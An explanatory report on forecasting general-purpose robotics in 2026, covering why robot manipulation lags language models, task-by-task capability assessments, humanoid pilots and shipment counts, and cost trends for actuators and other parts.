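# Forecasting general-purpose robotics from cost curves, data and investment

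## What is general-purpose robotics, and why is it said to lag behind language models?

A general-purpose robot can do many different physical tasks, including tasks in places and with objects it wasn't set up for. In *The Universal Robot* (1991), Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, imagined a mass-produced robot that, like a personal computer, could run many programs, for work ranging from light assembly to cleaning bathrooms. He expected the first generation between 2000 and 2010. No machine on sale in 2026 fits this description, and people close to the field disagree widely about when one will. Elon Musk of Tesla and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia think humanoid robots could be factory workers and butlers within a few years, according to The Robot Report. The newsletter Understanding AI (2026), after months of interviews with roboticists, estimated that it would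 take many years and perhaps decades.

The robots that sell in large numbers are narrower than general-purpose robots. A fixed industrial arm repeats a motion that an engineer programmed. A FANUC arm, for example, may weld the same joint on thousands of car frames. A robot vacuum finds its way around homes its makers never saw, but it does only one job and does not handle objects. Warehouse robots come closer to generality. Some only carry loads, but others reliably pick up thousands of kinds of object. Rivière and Denain (2026) explain in *Where Autonomy Works* that this is possible because the task is simple and the owner can design a stable building around the machine. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026), of the research group Epoch AI, estimate that 2025 production was about 570,000 arms, 33 million wheeled robots (most of them vacuums) and 16,000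 humanoids.

A humanoid robot has roughly the body plan of a person. It is not necessarily general-purpose, though investors often treat the two terms as synonyms. The head of the humanoid maker Figure argues that, in a world people built for themselves, one human-shaped body with a general interface could replace millions of special-purpose designs. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who quotes this argument, doubts it. Legs are also not the main difficulty. Théophile Gervet, president of the start-up Genesis AI, told Understanding AI that the unsolved problem is manipulation (handling objects, such as by grasping, moving, inserting, folding or assembling them), which "unlocks 90% plus of the value". A robot with two arms on a wheeled base could be general-purpose if its hands were good enough.

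### How a robot turns sensing into movement

Suppose someone asks a humanoid robot to put a glass in a dishwasher. The robot sees the kitchen through two to four cameras, some of which measure depth. Other sensors measure the position of each joint, the forces at the main joints and the tilt of the body, and some hands also have touch sensors. *Physical AI* (VerWey, 2026), a primer for policymakers, lists sensors, onboard computers, a battery, a frame and actuators as the five hardware systems that nearly every robot shares.

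The sensor readings go to the policy, the program that turns what a robot senses into movements. It is usually a trained neural network, and many recent policies have layers. A vision-language model, a network trained on images and text together, interprets the request and identifies the glass. A component built for robotics then plans the next stretch of movement. On a humanoid, a lower layer of fast controllers corrects the joints hundreds to thousands of times a second to keep the robot upright, as the Substack writer ameliakmichael describes.

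An actuator, the unit that moves a joint, carries out each correction. It usually combines a motor, a position sensor, drive electronics and a precision gearbox called a reducer. Electric motors spin fast but exert little turning force, and the reducer trades speed for force so that a small motor can lift a heavy limb. A humanoid contains 20 to 40 actuators. Once the fingers close, the glass shifts, the readings change, and the cycle starts again.

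Developers train a policy in three main ways, which they often combine. One is demonstration. A person controls the robot remotely, through a headset or a matching pair of arms, while a computer records the camera images and the movements. Training then adjusts the network until it produces similar movements when given similar images. This remote control is called teleoperation, and companies also use it simply to get work done. Teleoperation is laborious. The start-up Physical Intelligence needed 176 successful examples, about eight hours of data, to teach a robot to turn a sock inside out. Egocentric video, which people film from their own point of view while they do a task, costs less because it needs no robot. But it contains no robot movements for the network to copy, so developers usually mix it with teleoperated data.

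A policy can also be trained in a computer simulation, where nothing breaks and many copies can run at once. But some physical effects, such as friction, are hard to simulate accurately, so a policy that does well in simulation often does worse on a physical machine. Roboticists call this loss the sim-to-real gap.

The remaining method is reinforcement learning, or trial and error. A program scores each attempt and makes the higher-scoring movements more likely. Moravec sketched a version in 1991. His imagined kitchen robot bangs its elbow while chopping beef, a "pain" program lowers the weight on that way of chopping, and over time the robot switches to the other arm. A later model in his sketch rehearses the whole recipe in simulation first. Developers now do something similar, since trial and error on a physical robot is slow and hard on the machine.

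Developers hope to build a robot foundation model, a policy that they first train on large, varied data and then adapt to particular tasks or robots. Rivière and Denain found that every leading company uses one in its attempts at the hardest household and industrial tasks. The goal is transfer, which means doing a learned task with new objects, in new places or on a new robot without extensive retraining. Pete Florence, who runs the robotics company Generalist, gave Understanding AI an example of the remaining difficulty. A robot that has learned to put a lunchbox into a backpack with a zip is given a backpack with buckles, and it is unclear whether current robots would manage this.

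### The lag, and Moravec's observation

Language-model products have more than a billion users and do paid professional work, especially software development. Robots have nothing comparable. Robots that only have to get around already work commercially in warehouses, on streets and under water, and in 2026 one ran 100 metres in 8.86 seconds, faster than any human has. Robots lag in manipulation outside controlled settings. Of the eleven handling tasks that Rivière and Denain assessed in February 2026, from cable insertion to bed-making, only one, picking and placing varied items in warehouses, had reached full commercial use. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that in 2025 AI agents improved from about 12% to 66% on a test of real computer tasks, while robots succeeded at 12% of real household tasks. These are different tests, so the scores are not directly comparable. The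 more telling comparison is between robots' 12% success on real household tasks and the 89% reached on a simulated manipulation benchmark.

A better language model does not automatically make a better robot, either. Leet, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics*, had nine leading multimodal models directly control physical robot arms on six manipulation tasks. The models could do a variety of things with the arms, but not precisely or efficiently enough to finish the tasks within a practical number of actions. In the layered policies described above, the language-and-vision part can already find the glass, so improving it further does little for the grip.

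Moravec noticed this pattern long before chatbots existed. He recalled that in the early 1970s, researchers at MIT and Stanford attached cameras and robot arms to computers whose reasoning programs performed about as well as college freshmen. The best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and often failed altogether. Two decades later, his university had computers that played chess at grandmaster level, but the best available robot for moving the pieces was complex and unreliable. He concluded that, "in an absolute sense, reasoning is much easier than perceiving and acting". People now call this Moravec's paradox, the idea that tasks easy for people are hard for machines, and often the reverse.

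Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Animals have survived by seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and large parts of the human brain are efficiently organised for it. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than a hundred thousand years old, and people are not very good at it. We overlook the older skill because everybody has it. This is plausible, but it was proposed after the fact and does not settle what machines lack. Moravec thought they lacked computing power, and that a billion operations per second would be enough for a first universal robot. Ordinary computers passed that speed in the early 2000s, and no universal robot followed. His observation has held up much better than his diagnosis, which leaves room for at least four other explanations.

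### Four explanations and what they predict

The most common explanation is a lack of suitable data. Language models learn from books, code and web pages that people had already written for other purposes. Robots need synchronised records of what a machine sensed, did and touched, and *Teach and Grow* (2026), a proposal for a new robot-learning architecture, notes that these do not exist until someone runs a robot or a simulator. Ordinary images and video can teach a policy what a plate looks like, but the survey *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026) points out that they contain no contact forces and nothing about how a particular motor responds, so they cannot specify what a given robot should do. Robots also differ in build, so recordings from one machine are only partly useful for training another. The Berkeley roboticist Ken Goldberg calls the shortfall a "100,000-year data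 gap", but in *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* (2025) he argues that conventional engineering can close it, so the shortage does not necessarily call for collecting more of every kind of data.

If data is the limit, a robot that fails alone should succeed under teleoperation, because the motors and cameras are the same and only the controller has changed. A contributor to the forum thread *Are robotics bottlenecked on hardware or software?* used this reasoning. Teleoperated robots can already fold sheets and get around cluttered rooms, so the contributor argued that a program that controlled them as well as a person does would immediately be wildly profitable. Tesla's humanoids served drinks at a 2024 event, apparently with people at the controls. Such successes show that the hardware is good enough, at least for the task in question. They do not fully establish that data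 is the limit, since a better training method might get more out of the recordings already available. The data explanation also predicts that skill should climb steadily as developers add data of the right kind, and that prediction needs to hold too.

According to the hardware explanation, the limits of a robot's body would hold back even better programs. VerWey notes that batteries, motors, sensors and actuators improve far more slowly than algorithms, and that companies share no standard parts, which keeps suppliers' batches small and costs high. A stronger version holds that hardware also causes the shortage of data, because a hand with no sense of touch cannot record touch, however many hours a person spends operating it. If hardware is the limit, robots should fail both on their own and under human control. Something like this happened in 2025 to researchers at Stanford and Simon Fraser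 University, whose system let a person control a humanoid's whole body. The control worked well, but the motors tended to overheat after five to ten minutes.

Failure under teleoperation is weaker evidence against a robot's hardware than success is evidence for it, unless the failure has an obvious hardware cause, such as an overheating motor. An operator who sees through the robot's cameras but feels nothing through its fingers may drop a glass because the interface is poor.

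One explanation for the lag is a lack of money. Software can pay off quickly and in many uses at once, but a robot maker has to fund factories and parts for years before it knows what will sell. A general-purpose robot must also compete, job by job, with human workers and with purpose-built equipment that does one thing more cheaply. Thin margins on components keep new firms out as well. On this view, the science may be ready enough, but nobody has paid to do it at scale. If so, progress should speed up after a surge in funding, and such a surge is now under way. Venture investors have put nearly $12 billion into humanoid start-ups in 2026, more than double the record set in 2025, according to figures from the data firm Dealroom reported in *Investors have put nearly $12 billion into humanoid robots this year* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Faster progress would also fit the data and hardware explanations,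 because money buys teleoperation hours and better robot hands, so one would have to look at what the money bought. Several well-funded years without faster progress would count against only the money explanation.

The fourth explanation is that physical work is harder to do acceptably, because errors do more damage and there are many rare cases to handle. A chatbot's mistake stays on a screen until a person decides to act on it, as Oana Jinga of the warehouse-robot company Dexory told Lichtenberg, whereas a robot's mistake can kill somebody. Language models could be sold while they were still often wrong, but robots mostly cannot, so part of the lag may come from the higher standard robots must meet before anyone will use them. Small errors also matter more in handling objects than in moving around. A robot can be ten centimetres off when it crosses a room, but not when it reaches for a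 glass. Errors also accumulate over a long job. If a hypothetical job has 100 steps and each step independently succeeds 99% of the time, the robot completes the job without a mistake about 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, the figure is about 90%.

Successful demonstrations are least likely to include the events that decide whether a robot is useful, such as unstable grasps, near collisions and the odd situations that earlier mistakes create. This explanation therefore overlaps with the one about data, but it leads to different predictions. Robots should spread first where mistakes have minor consequences or where someone controls the surroundings. The time between a good demonstration and unattended work should stay long even when average success is high, and more recordings of ordinary cases should do little to shorten it. Teleoperation cannot separate the two explanations, because a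 human operator brings common sense about odd cases as well as other skills.

### Why one forecast is not enough

A single date for the arrival of robots combines four quantities that can change at different speeds. Capability is what a robot can do, where, and how reliably. Cost includes the bill of materials, which is the summed cost of a robot's parts without assembly, development or profit, but historically even a robot's sticker price has been well under half of what it costs to deploy one. Production is how many units factories can turn out, and adoption is how many customers install them and keep them running. Denain and Rivière argue for treating production separately because developers can copy software almost instantly, but somebody has to build every robot. If robots became able to do most manual work next year, demand would jump suddenly (a demand shock), but the industry made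 about 16,000 humanoids in 2025, while billions of people do physical work.

Which of these estimates matters most depends on the explanation one favours. If data is the limit, capability could improve abruptly, and an update could spread the new skill to suitable robots already in service. Further growth would then depend on how fast new robots could be produced. If hardware is the limit, each gain requires new parts and new factories, so capability, cost and production should all change more slowly. If money is the limit, the present surge in investment would ease the shortage within a few years. If rare cases and costly errors are the main obstacle, capability may look impressive long before adoption follows, and a forecaster who watches only the demonstrations will predict adoption too early.

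## What can robots do on their own in 2026?

Companies publish many videos of robots doing chores, but the videos seldom show how many attempts failed or whether the robot had practised in the same room. In February 2026, Rivière and Denain tried to judge robots more strictly. They picked fourteen tasks from industry, homes and navigation, and looked at the best available robot of any shape for each. They counted only robots that sense, decide and act without human control, which excludes most industrial robots in service.

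Each task received one of five levels based on reliability, speed compared with a person, cost and operating constraints, and transfer. At the early research stage, robots have shown only fragments of the task. At "significant limits in lab", they have individual skills that work only under severe constraints. At "validated in lab", they do most of the task with reasonable reliability in controlled settings, so a company could consider using them. In a pilot deployment, robots do real work in a limited area or scope. Production deployment requires commercial use with proven economic value, at the safety and quality the field expects.

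| Level in February 2026 | Handling tasks | Navigation tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Production deployment | Picking and placing varied items | Underwater inspection |
| Pilot deployment | None | Carrying a person through a building; delivering food |
| Validated in lab | Sorting packages; folding basic laundry; tidying a bedroom | None |
| Significant limits in lab | Connecting cables inside a PC; inserting small objects; watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the trash | None |
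| Early research stage | Assembling IKEA furniture; cooking simple meals | None |

Warehouse picking reached the top level under favourable conditions. Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed arm, takes items from storage pods and stows them in compartments. It adjusts its grip to items as different as a book and a bag of sweets, works at nearly human speed, and calls a person when it cannot handle an item. But it works in a zone without people, and its hardware allows only small movements. Boston Dynamics' Stretch unloads heavy boxes from containers, apparently faster than people, though an employee has to bring it to the right spot. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that such systems succeed more than 99% of the time.

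Sorting packages ranked two levels lower, although it looks similar. In an uncut one-hour video, a Figure humanoid turned packages so that a scanner could read the barcodes, and moved plastic bags more gently than cardboard boxes. It got over 95% right, but worked at about a quarter of an average worker's speed, and Figure did not show it handling other types of package. Rivière and Denain thought it was reliable enough for a first limited deployment but knew of none.

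Inserting small objects ranked lower still because each success was specific to one set-up. ByteDance's robot threads a shoelace through an eyelet in 83% of attempts. Google DeepMind's robot laced a shoe in 70% of attempts with an easy set-up and 40% with a messy one. Physical Intelligence's robot can turn a key in a lock, but it averaged only about 52% across the set of hard tasks that included the key. No company showed its robot with a different key or shoe, and few people would buy a robot that opens only the lock it trained on. The skills did arrive quickly, though. The person who devised the set of tasks had expected the key to require force sensing, and he said in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* that he had "wildly underestimated" what a robot could do with cameras and a simple gripper.

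Robots had barely started to assemble furniture. The closest attempt was a Berkeley robot that positioned one type of plank while a person drove all the screws, and the last plank needed special handles.

In homes, robots could often do parts of a task but not all of it. They had loaded dishwashers and wiped counters, but none had cleaned a kitchen from start to finish. They had grilled meat and made sandwiches, but often from ingredients that people had already cut, and none had learned a new recipe from a few demonstrations. Robots were further along with laundry. Physical Intelligence reported 95% success on T-shirts and shorts and 75% on harder items such as jeans. DYNA Robotics had folded more than 200,000 towels for ten paying commercial clients in three months, though towels are much more uniform than a family's laundry.

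Navigation is the most mature robot skill. Underwater vehicles inspect pipes and cables for paying customers, wheeled robots deliver meals for Uber Eats in parts of Japan, and autonomous wheelchairs carry passengers between floors at Narita Airport. Simulation prepares robots better for navigation than for handling objects, because moving around doesn't involve delicate contact forces. The remaining limits are mostly practical. Delivery robots serve small zones and sometimes get stuck in the road, and the best four-legged robots operate for only two hours on a charge.

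### Why transfer matters more than speed

Robots are typically three to ten times slower than people, but Rivière and Denain do not consider speed the main obstacle. A robot can work 20 hours a day. For illustration, at a third of human speed, it would do almost seven hours of human work in that time. At a tenth, it would do only two, so long hours make up for much less of the speed gap in the slowest machines. Even a very slow home robot saves its owner time, though, if it works while they are out.

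Longer hours cannot make up for a lack of transfer. A warehouse owner can keep the surroundings stable, but at home people buy new pans, change their duvets and move the furniture, and nobody wants to retrain a robot each time. In a factory, a robot that can do only one trained task competes with purpose-built machinery that usually does it better. Most demonstrations featured robots that developers had tuned for one task in one place, so Rivière and Denain assumed no transfer unless somebody had shown it. That assumption is sensible, but few companies had tested transfer, so the finding partly reflects missing evidence, and some robots may have transferred their skills better than anyone had measured.

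Rivière and Denain's strongest controlled evidence for robot foundation models comes from the Toyota Research Institute. Its researchers compared a pretrained policy, fine-tuned for each task, with specialist policies that each learned a single task. Over 1,800 real and 47,000 simulated trials, the pretrained policy matched or beat the specialists on nearly all tasks. This supports pretraining as a starting point, but about 96% of the trials took place in simulation, and the pretrained policy still needed data for each task. Matching a specialist is also easier than doing a task for which nobody has collected data.

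Another possible shortcut is to have a language model supervise the policy, since the language model contains far more knowledge about objects and instructions. Anthropic tried this and found that newer models are better at recognising when a proposed movement will fail. But a policy with a supervisor usually did worse than the same policy on its own, although the best supervisors closed most of the gap. The strongest models helped on tasks that the policy could not do alone. General knowledge therefore seems to help with tasks at the limit of a robot's abilities, but it does not replace skill in handling objects.

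### What changed later in 2026

In September 2026 Figure tested whether its humanoids' skills transfer to new homes. The robots, running a model named Helix 2.5, attempted three chores in 30 homes they had never entered: tidying toys in a living room, folding towels and making a bed (Salvador, 2026, *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*).

Park (2026) reports in the Korean-language *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* that Figure collected no data in the test homes and kept the test toys, towels and bedding out of the task training data. Staff scattered 13 to 15 toys around each room, left the towels crumpled and messed up the beds. A trial succeeded only if the robot finished the whole chore without a person having to step in for safety. The robots made 67% of the beds, folded and put away all four towels in 62% of trials, and cleared every toy in 40%. Overall,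 they succeeded in 237 of 420 trials, or 56%. A model with the same architecture and task data, but without pretraining on Figure's recordings of human behaviour, succeeded in 35.

These percentages depend heavily on scoring the whole chore rather than each object. Suppose a room has 14 toys and the robot's chance of picking up each one is independent of the others. A 40% success rate for the room then implies about 94% for each toy. To clear 90% of rooms, the robot would need more than 99% for each toy, which means making about one-eighth as many errors per toy. A viewer watching it pick up a single toy would hardly notice the change.

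The robots had learned each chore elsewhere, and Figure used a separately fine-tuned policy for each one. The test therefore measured transfer to new homes and objects, not to new kinds of chore. Even so, Helix 2.5 improved on the previous model, Helix 02, which needed data from the place where it would work. Helix 2.5 matched Helix 02's single-site success rate in homes it had never seen, with half as much task data, according to 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026). For these chores, new surroundings have become less of an obstacle, and reliability may now be the larger one. The robots are still slow, taking more than five minutes to fold four towels, according to 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026).

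Tidying and laundry still belong at "validated in lab" on Rivière and Denain's scale, though the evidence of transfer is far better than it was in February. They estimated that a robot that folded laundry and cleaned with more than 90% reliability could open a large consumer market even at about $20,000. Figure's robots are well short of that reliability.

Some gaps in other household tasks have closed too. In February nobody had shown a robot lifting a trash bag out of an indoor bin, and a person usually prepared a cooking robot's ingredients. Physical Intelligence's newer π0.7 model can take out a trash bag, peel vegetables and use an espresso machine in various places without task-specific training. It can also fold a T-shirt on a robot that had never trained to fold laundry. This goes further than Figure's test in that the robot itself was new to the job. Generalist's robots have also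 improvised, and one swept up items with a banana that someone had put in front of it. But cooking a meal or cleaning a kitchen requires many such skills in a row, so the lower verdicts have probably moved up by one level at most.

### Pilots and paid work

Figure's home trials took place in real homes, but they were demonstrations because nobody depended on the result. In a pilot, robots work in a customer's operations. In 2025 an older Figure robot spent ten months at BMW's plant in South Carolina, where it placed sheet-metal parts for welding. Salvador reports that it moved more than 90,000 parts in about 1,250 hours, or roughly 72 an hour. BMW also added safety barriers and partitions and improved the factory's 5G coverage, so the result depended partly on preparing the site.

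Robot pilots spread in 2026. Audi and Agile Robots are testing humanoids on a task that Audi's workers do a million times a day, and AGCO plans to put Agility's Digit to work in a Kansas farm-equipment factory in 2027, according to HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index*. Digit will also inspect aircraft in an 18-month test at a US air base, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Robotics & physical AI*. In China, Galbot announced in March that its robot had passed tests on the production lines of the battery maker CATL. CATL already uses humanoids to plug flexible cables into battery packs at human speed and with 99% reliability. That is better than the February finding on cables might suggest, but these connectors are easier to reach than those inside a PC case.

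Some robots are in paid use, mostly for narrow jobs. Amazon now runs a 62-billion-parameter model on 500 robots, according to HumanoidMegaHub. AgiBot, the largest humanoid maker, has installed groups of its G2 robots on production lines for consumer electronics and car parts. By June the start-up Robot.com had placed nearly 40 wheeled humanoids with about a dozen customers, according to 智东西's *联手Physical Intelligence，美国配送机器人创企进军人形机器人* (2026). One of these humanoids loads food into delivery robots at a golf course in New York.

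Physical Intelligence is taking another route by letting other companies adapt its models. Its *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes a wheel loader in Utah that fills a dump truck on a commercial site with nobody in the cab. It also describes a robot that smooths the edges of metal parts for its own assembly, after four days of work by the team that built it. Each partner repeats the same cycle of recording demonstrations, training the model, testing it on the robot and using the failures to decide what to record next. Four days is a small effort for an industrial job, but each new job still requires additional work.

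Revenue is a rough check on all this. Physical Intelligence has none yet, according to people cited in Dina (2026), *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet*. Its competitor Skild AI said in September that its revenue was running at more than $100 million a year, so some customers pay for general-purpose robot software.

Home robots are further behind. 1X takes pre-orders for its NEO humanoid at $20,000, but the robot will arrive with only basic autonomy. Salvador reports that owners can schedule an expert to supervise it remotely for unfamiliar or complicated chores. A chore that a remote worker completes is not evidence that the robot can do it alone.

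### Who buys humanoid robots

Sales figures look much more impressive than these deployments. Counterpoint Research (2026) counted more than 22,000 humanoids shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as many as a year earlier. Another 16,000 in the third quarter took the year's total above 38,000. Counts for the first half vary widely. Smart Analytics Global counted 19,100, and the research firm IDC counted nearly 25,000 (Koetsier, 2026, *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share*). A Chinese industry alliance reported more than 30,000 from Chinese makers alone (ChinaTechNews, 2026, *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China*).

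| Count for the first half of 2026 | Total | AgiBot | Unitree | All other makers (by subtraction) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | 19,100 | 8,400 | 5,900 | about 4,800 |
| Counterpoint Research | 22,000 | 9,700 | 7,000 | about 5,300 |
| IDC | 25,000 | 8,600 | 5,000 | about 11,400 |

The firms disagree even about the largest makers. IDC has the lowest figure for Unitree but the highest total, because it attributes more than twice as many robots to smaller makers as its rivals do. It may cover more companies or define humanoids more broadly, as there is no standard definition. About 1,400 of the robots AgiBot shipped in 2025 were mobile manipulators, according to *AGIBOT Ranks #1 Global Humanoid Shipments 2025*, and a firm that counts only two-legged robots would leave them out. Firms also differ on what counts as a shipment. Morgan Stanley's forecast for China covers only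 external sales and omits prototypes, pre-order trials and robots that makers use themselves, according to an item published by the Shanghai Stock Exchange (2026).

China's share of humanoid robot shipments depends on whether one counts customers or manufacturers. The 77.9% in TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026) is the share that went to Chinese customers, while Chinese companies made about 95% of the robots in the same IDC count.

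Counterpoint estimates that more than 60% of shipments went to entertainment, performance, research and the production of training data, about 19% to service and guidance, 13% to manufacturing and 5% to warehousing. That would put roughly 4,000 of the 22,000 robots in factories and warehouses. IDC's figures are similar, with about 69% going to laboratories, classrooms, exhibition stages and government data centres, down from 83.8% a year earlier. But TechNode (2026) reports that Smart Analytics Global classes more than 70% of shipments as industrial and commercial. Differences in how the research firms define their categories probably explain much of the gap. AgiBot's small X2, for example, is popular in China's rental market for performances, and a research firm could reasonably count a robot rented for dancing as either entertainment or commercial. In the third quarter, theme parks, shops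 and other public venues accounted for most of the growth.

Shipments are a poor measure of what robots can do on their own, because a robot can be sold for uses that don't require it to handle unfamiliar objects without help. It may repeat a fixed routine on a stage or record training examples under teleoperation in a data-collection centre. A university may buy one to work on improving its still-poor policies. Shipments also leave out some of the most capable systems, such as Amazon's warehouse arms and the software that Physical Intelligence supplies for other companies' machines. Figure, whose robots made beds in 30 unfamiliar homes, shipped a few hundred humanoids at most in 2025, while AgiBot and Unitree each shipped more than 5,000, according to Omdia figures in Fortune (2026). Hours of unattended paid work, and how often a person has to step in, would be much better measures of capability,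 but companies rarely publish either.

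## How fast are robots and their parts getting cheaper?

In 2024 a full-size humanoid cost several hundred thousand yuan, and some cost more than a million, according to 中金在线's *人形机器人，价格真崩了？* (2026). In June 2026 the Chinese maker Unitree cut the starting price of its R1 humanoid from 39,900 yuan (about $5,800) to 29,900 yuan, according to Xinhua's *Unitree makes humanoid robots more affordable* (2026). These are very different machines, and neither price shows what the robot costs to make. A forecaster has to work out how much of the fall comes from cheaper production and how long it can continue.

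### Wright's law and its record

The usual starting point is Wright's law. In 1936 Theodore Wright, who studied aircraft production, proposed that unit cost falls as a power of the number of units ever made:

cost = first-unit cost × (cumulative units)^(−b)

Each doubling of cumulative production multiplies cost by 2^(−b), so a larger exponent b means cost falls faster. Forecasters usually quote the learning rate, 1 − 2^(−b), which is the percentage by which cost falls per doubling. An exponent of 0.32 gives a learning rate of 20%. At that rate, if the 1,000th robot cost $50,000, the 2,000th would cost $40,000 and the 4,000th $32,000. For each further doubling, makers must build as many robots as they have built so far.

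Another rule assumes that cost falls by a fixed percentage each year, regardless of production. Researchers call it a generalised Moore's law, after the steady improvement of computer chips. It gives the same forecasts as a learning curve while output grows at a constant rate. For example, if cumulative production doubles every year, a 10% learning rate, meaning a 10% fall in cost per doubling, is the same as a 10% fall per year.

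Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested six rules for forecasting costs on 62 technologies, from beer to transistors. They fitted each rule to the data up to a past year and compared its forecasts with later costs. Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind because production of almost everything in the sample had grown roughly exponentially. Forecast errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between rules. The errors were also large. For household solar electricity in 2030, the researchers forecast 2 cents per kilowatt-hour, with an expected range of 0.4 to 11 cents.

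Products don't always get cheaper over time. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) compares three energy technologies. The price of coal has shown no long-term trend in 150 years, and American nuclear electricity became two or three times more expensive. Solar modules became about 2,330 times cheaper between 1956 and 2013. Factories make robots in standard units, as they do solar modules, which is a reason to expect robot prices to fall but doesn't show how fast.

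Farmer and Lafond also worked out how large the errors of a fixed-decline forecast should be. In their basic model, the variance of the error is proportional to τ + τ²/m, where τ is the number of years ahead and m is the number of past yearly changes in the record. The first term covers future shocks, and the second covers uncertainty about the trend. Humanoids have a very short price record, which makes long forecasts especially uncertain. A ten-year forecast based on two yearly changes has a variance factor of 60, compared with 15 for one based on twenty, so its typical error is twice as large.

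The choice between the two rules starts to matter when production suddenly speeds up, as it would if robots became widely useful. Only Wright's law then implies that costs will fall faster. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, found that past data rarely show which rule fits better, because production of most of their 51 products grew so smoothly. They also warn that lower prices can increase sales as well as result from them. Humanoid makers cut prices partly to sell more, so a curve fitted to robot prices and sales probably overstates how much makers learned.

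A forecaster must also decide whose production counts as experience. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (2026) compares cost models for energy, including one in which a country's costs follow worldwide deployment and others in which they depend on the country's own. Chinese companies make nearly all humanoids, so if only domestic production counts, makers elsewhere have gained little of the experience that lowers costs.

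### What is in a humanoid's bill of materials

Parts for one humanoid currently cost roughly $30,000 to $150,000, according to McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins*. Actuators account for 40 to 60% of that. Sensors make up 10 to 20%, computers and control electronics 10 to 15%, and the frame and the batteries 5 to 10% each. Wiring, cooling and other items are the rest.

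Industry Europe reports that the market-research firm IDTechEx examined more than 50 humanoids and prototypes and found that they typically had 31 actuators, not counting the hands. Those actuators made up about 56% of the robot's weight. If actuators were half of a $45,000 bill, each would cost about $730. Most of the difficulty in an actuator is in the mechanism between the motor and the limb, and the motor is rarely the expensive part.

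Many arm joints use a strain-wave reducer. The motor turns an oval plug inside a thin, flexible steel cup, pressing the cup's teeth into a rigid ring that has slightly more teeth, so the joint turns once for about every 50 to 160 turns of the motor. The teeth must mesh with almost no play, and the cup must survive being bent millions of times. McKinsey notes that makers need dedicated tooling and precise measuring equipment and face long approval periods, and that only a few firms supply these reducers.

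A planetary roller screw turns rotation into a straight push, which suits a leg that has to lift a heavy body. Threaded rollers between a central screw and a nut spread the load over many points of contact, and all the threads have to match closely. humanoid.guide's *The Humanoid Actuation Report* (2026) attributes the limit on supply to a single manufacturing operation. Ordinary ball screws are cheaper because machine-tool makers buy them in bulk, but roller screws have no comparable market outside robotics.

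Both parts, like other robot parts, stay expensive because they are made in small batches, and robot makers cannot promise larger orders while their robots cost so much. Most of them therefore design their own actuators, and each pays the full development cost itself.

### Which parts are getting cheaper

McKinsey says many suppliers already make motors, bearings, cameras, battery cells and lidar (sensors that measure distance with laser light) at scale, and credits electric cars with bringing costs down. Chinese firms are also cutting the price of motors made specially for robot joints, so quickly that humanoid.guide treats any published price as a snapshot. But the fall in motor prices depends on rare-earth magnets, and China has about 90% of the world's rare-earth processing capacity.

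Japanese firms led the market for strain-wave reducers for decades. After those firms' patents expired, Chinese firms entered and drove prices down sharply. Humanoid.guide says cheap labour does not explain the drop, but it also describes overcapacity and a price war among suppliers, so prices can rise again when weaker firms close.

Roller screws are at an earlier stage. A few European firms have dominated the market, but Chinese companies, some from the car industry, are now adding capacity. Shuanglin, which makes the motor drives that slide car seats, moved into roller screws because both products need thread machining and gear-making, according to its chairman in China Daily's *Humanoid robots enter mass market* (2026). The consultancy Bain expects roller screws and six-axis force sensors to become 70 to 80% cheaper as more companies make them, according to *Humanoid Robots' Production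 Costs to Drop 70% Over Next Decade, Report Says* (Qian, 2025).

Six-axis force sensors, which measure push and twist in every direction, are expensive because they need careful calibration by technicians, their production involves little automation, and neither cars nor phones create demand for them. Even so, humanoid.guide reports that torque sensors have fallen in price more steeply than any other humanoid component, and that touch sensors have also become much cheaper. Designers can also avoid some of the expense by using legs with low gear ratios, between 5:1 and 10:1. A force on the foot then passes back to the motor and changes its current, so the robot can estimate the force without a separate sensor. Stiff, high-ratio joints block that signal, so they need one.

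Growth in robot production will hardly change the prices of cameras and batteries, which are already cheap for reasons unrelated to robots. Factories make about 7 billion cameras a year, and Denain and Rivière calculate that a million humanoids would need less than 0.1% of them. Even if these prices did fall, the savings would not matter much. For illustration, halving the cost of the computers, frame and batteries together would cut the bill of materials by 10 to 18%, while halving the cost of the actuators alone would cut it by 20 to 30%.

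### Price histories

Industrial arms have the longest price record. The economists Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels found that average prices in six rich countries fell by about half between 1990 and 2005 (roughly 4.5% a year), and by about four-fifths after adjusting for quality (roughly 10% a year). The quality adjustment matters for any robot, because list prices don't show when a buyer gets a better machine for the same money.

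Prices of four-legged robots have fallen much faster. Denain and Rivière put entry-level models at about $1,600 and find that Chinese makers undercut Boston Dynamics by more than 90%. Much of that gap reflects different products, since Boston Dynamics sells a larger machine for industrial inspection. Unitree's models give a better comparison over time. The Go1 cost 16,000 yuan in 2021 and the Go2 cost 9,997 yuan in 2023, according to a teaching case from 中国管理案例共享中心. 郑 (2026) reports in *宇树科技 IPO路演 募资近半投向“大脑”研发* that the cheapest Go2 still cost just under 10,000 yuan in August 2026.

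The entry price stopped falling, but production kept getting cheaper, and Unitree kept a good part of the saving. Its gross margin on four-legged robots rose from 43.7% in 2023 to 56.7% in 2025. If the average price had stayed level, unit cost would have fallen 23% over those two years. Unitree says its average prices also fell, in which case unit cost fell further.

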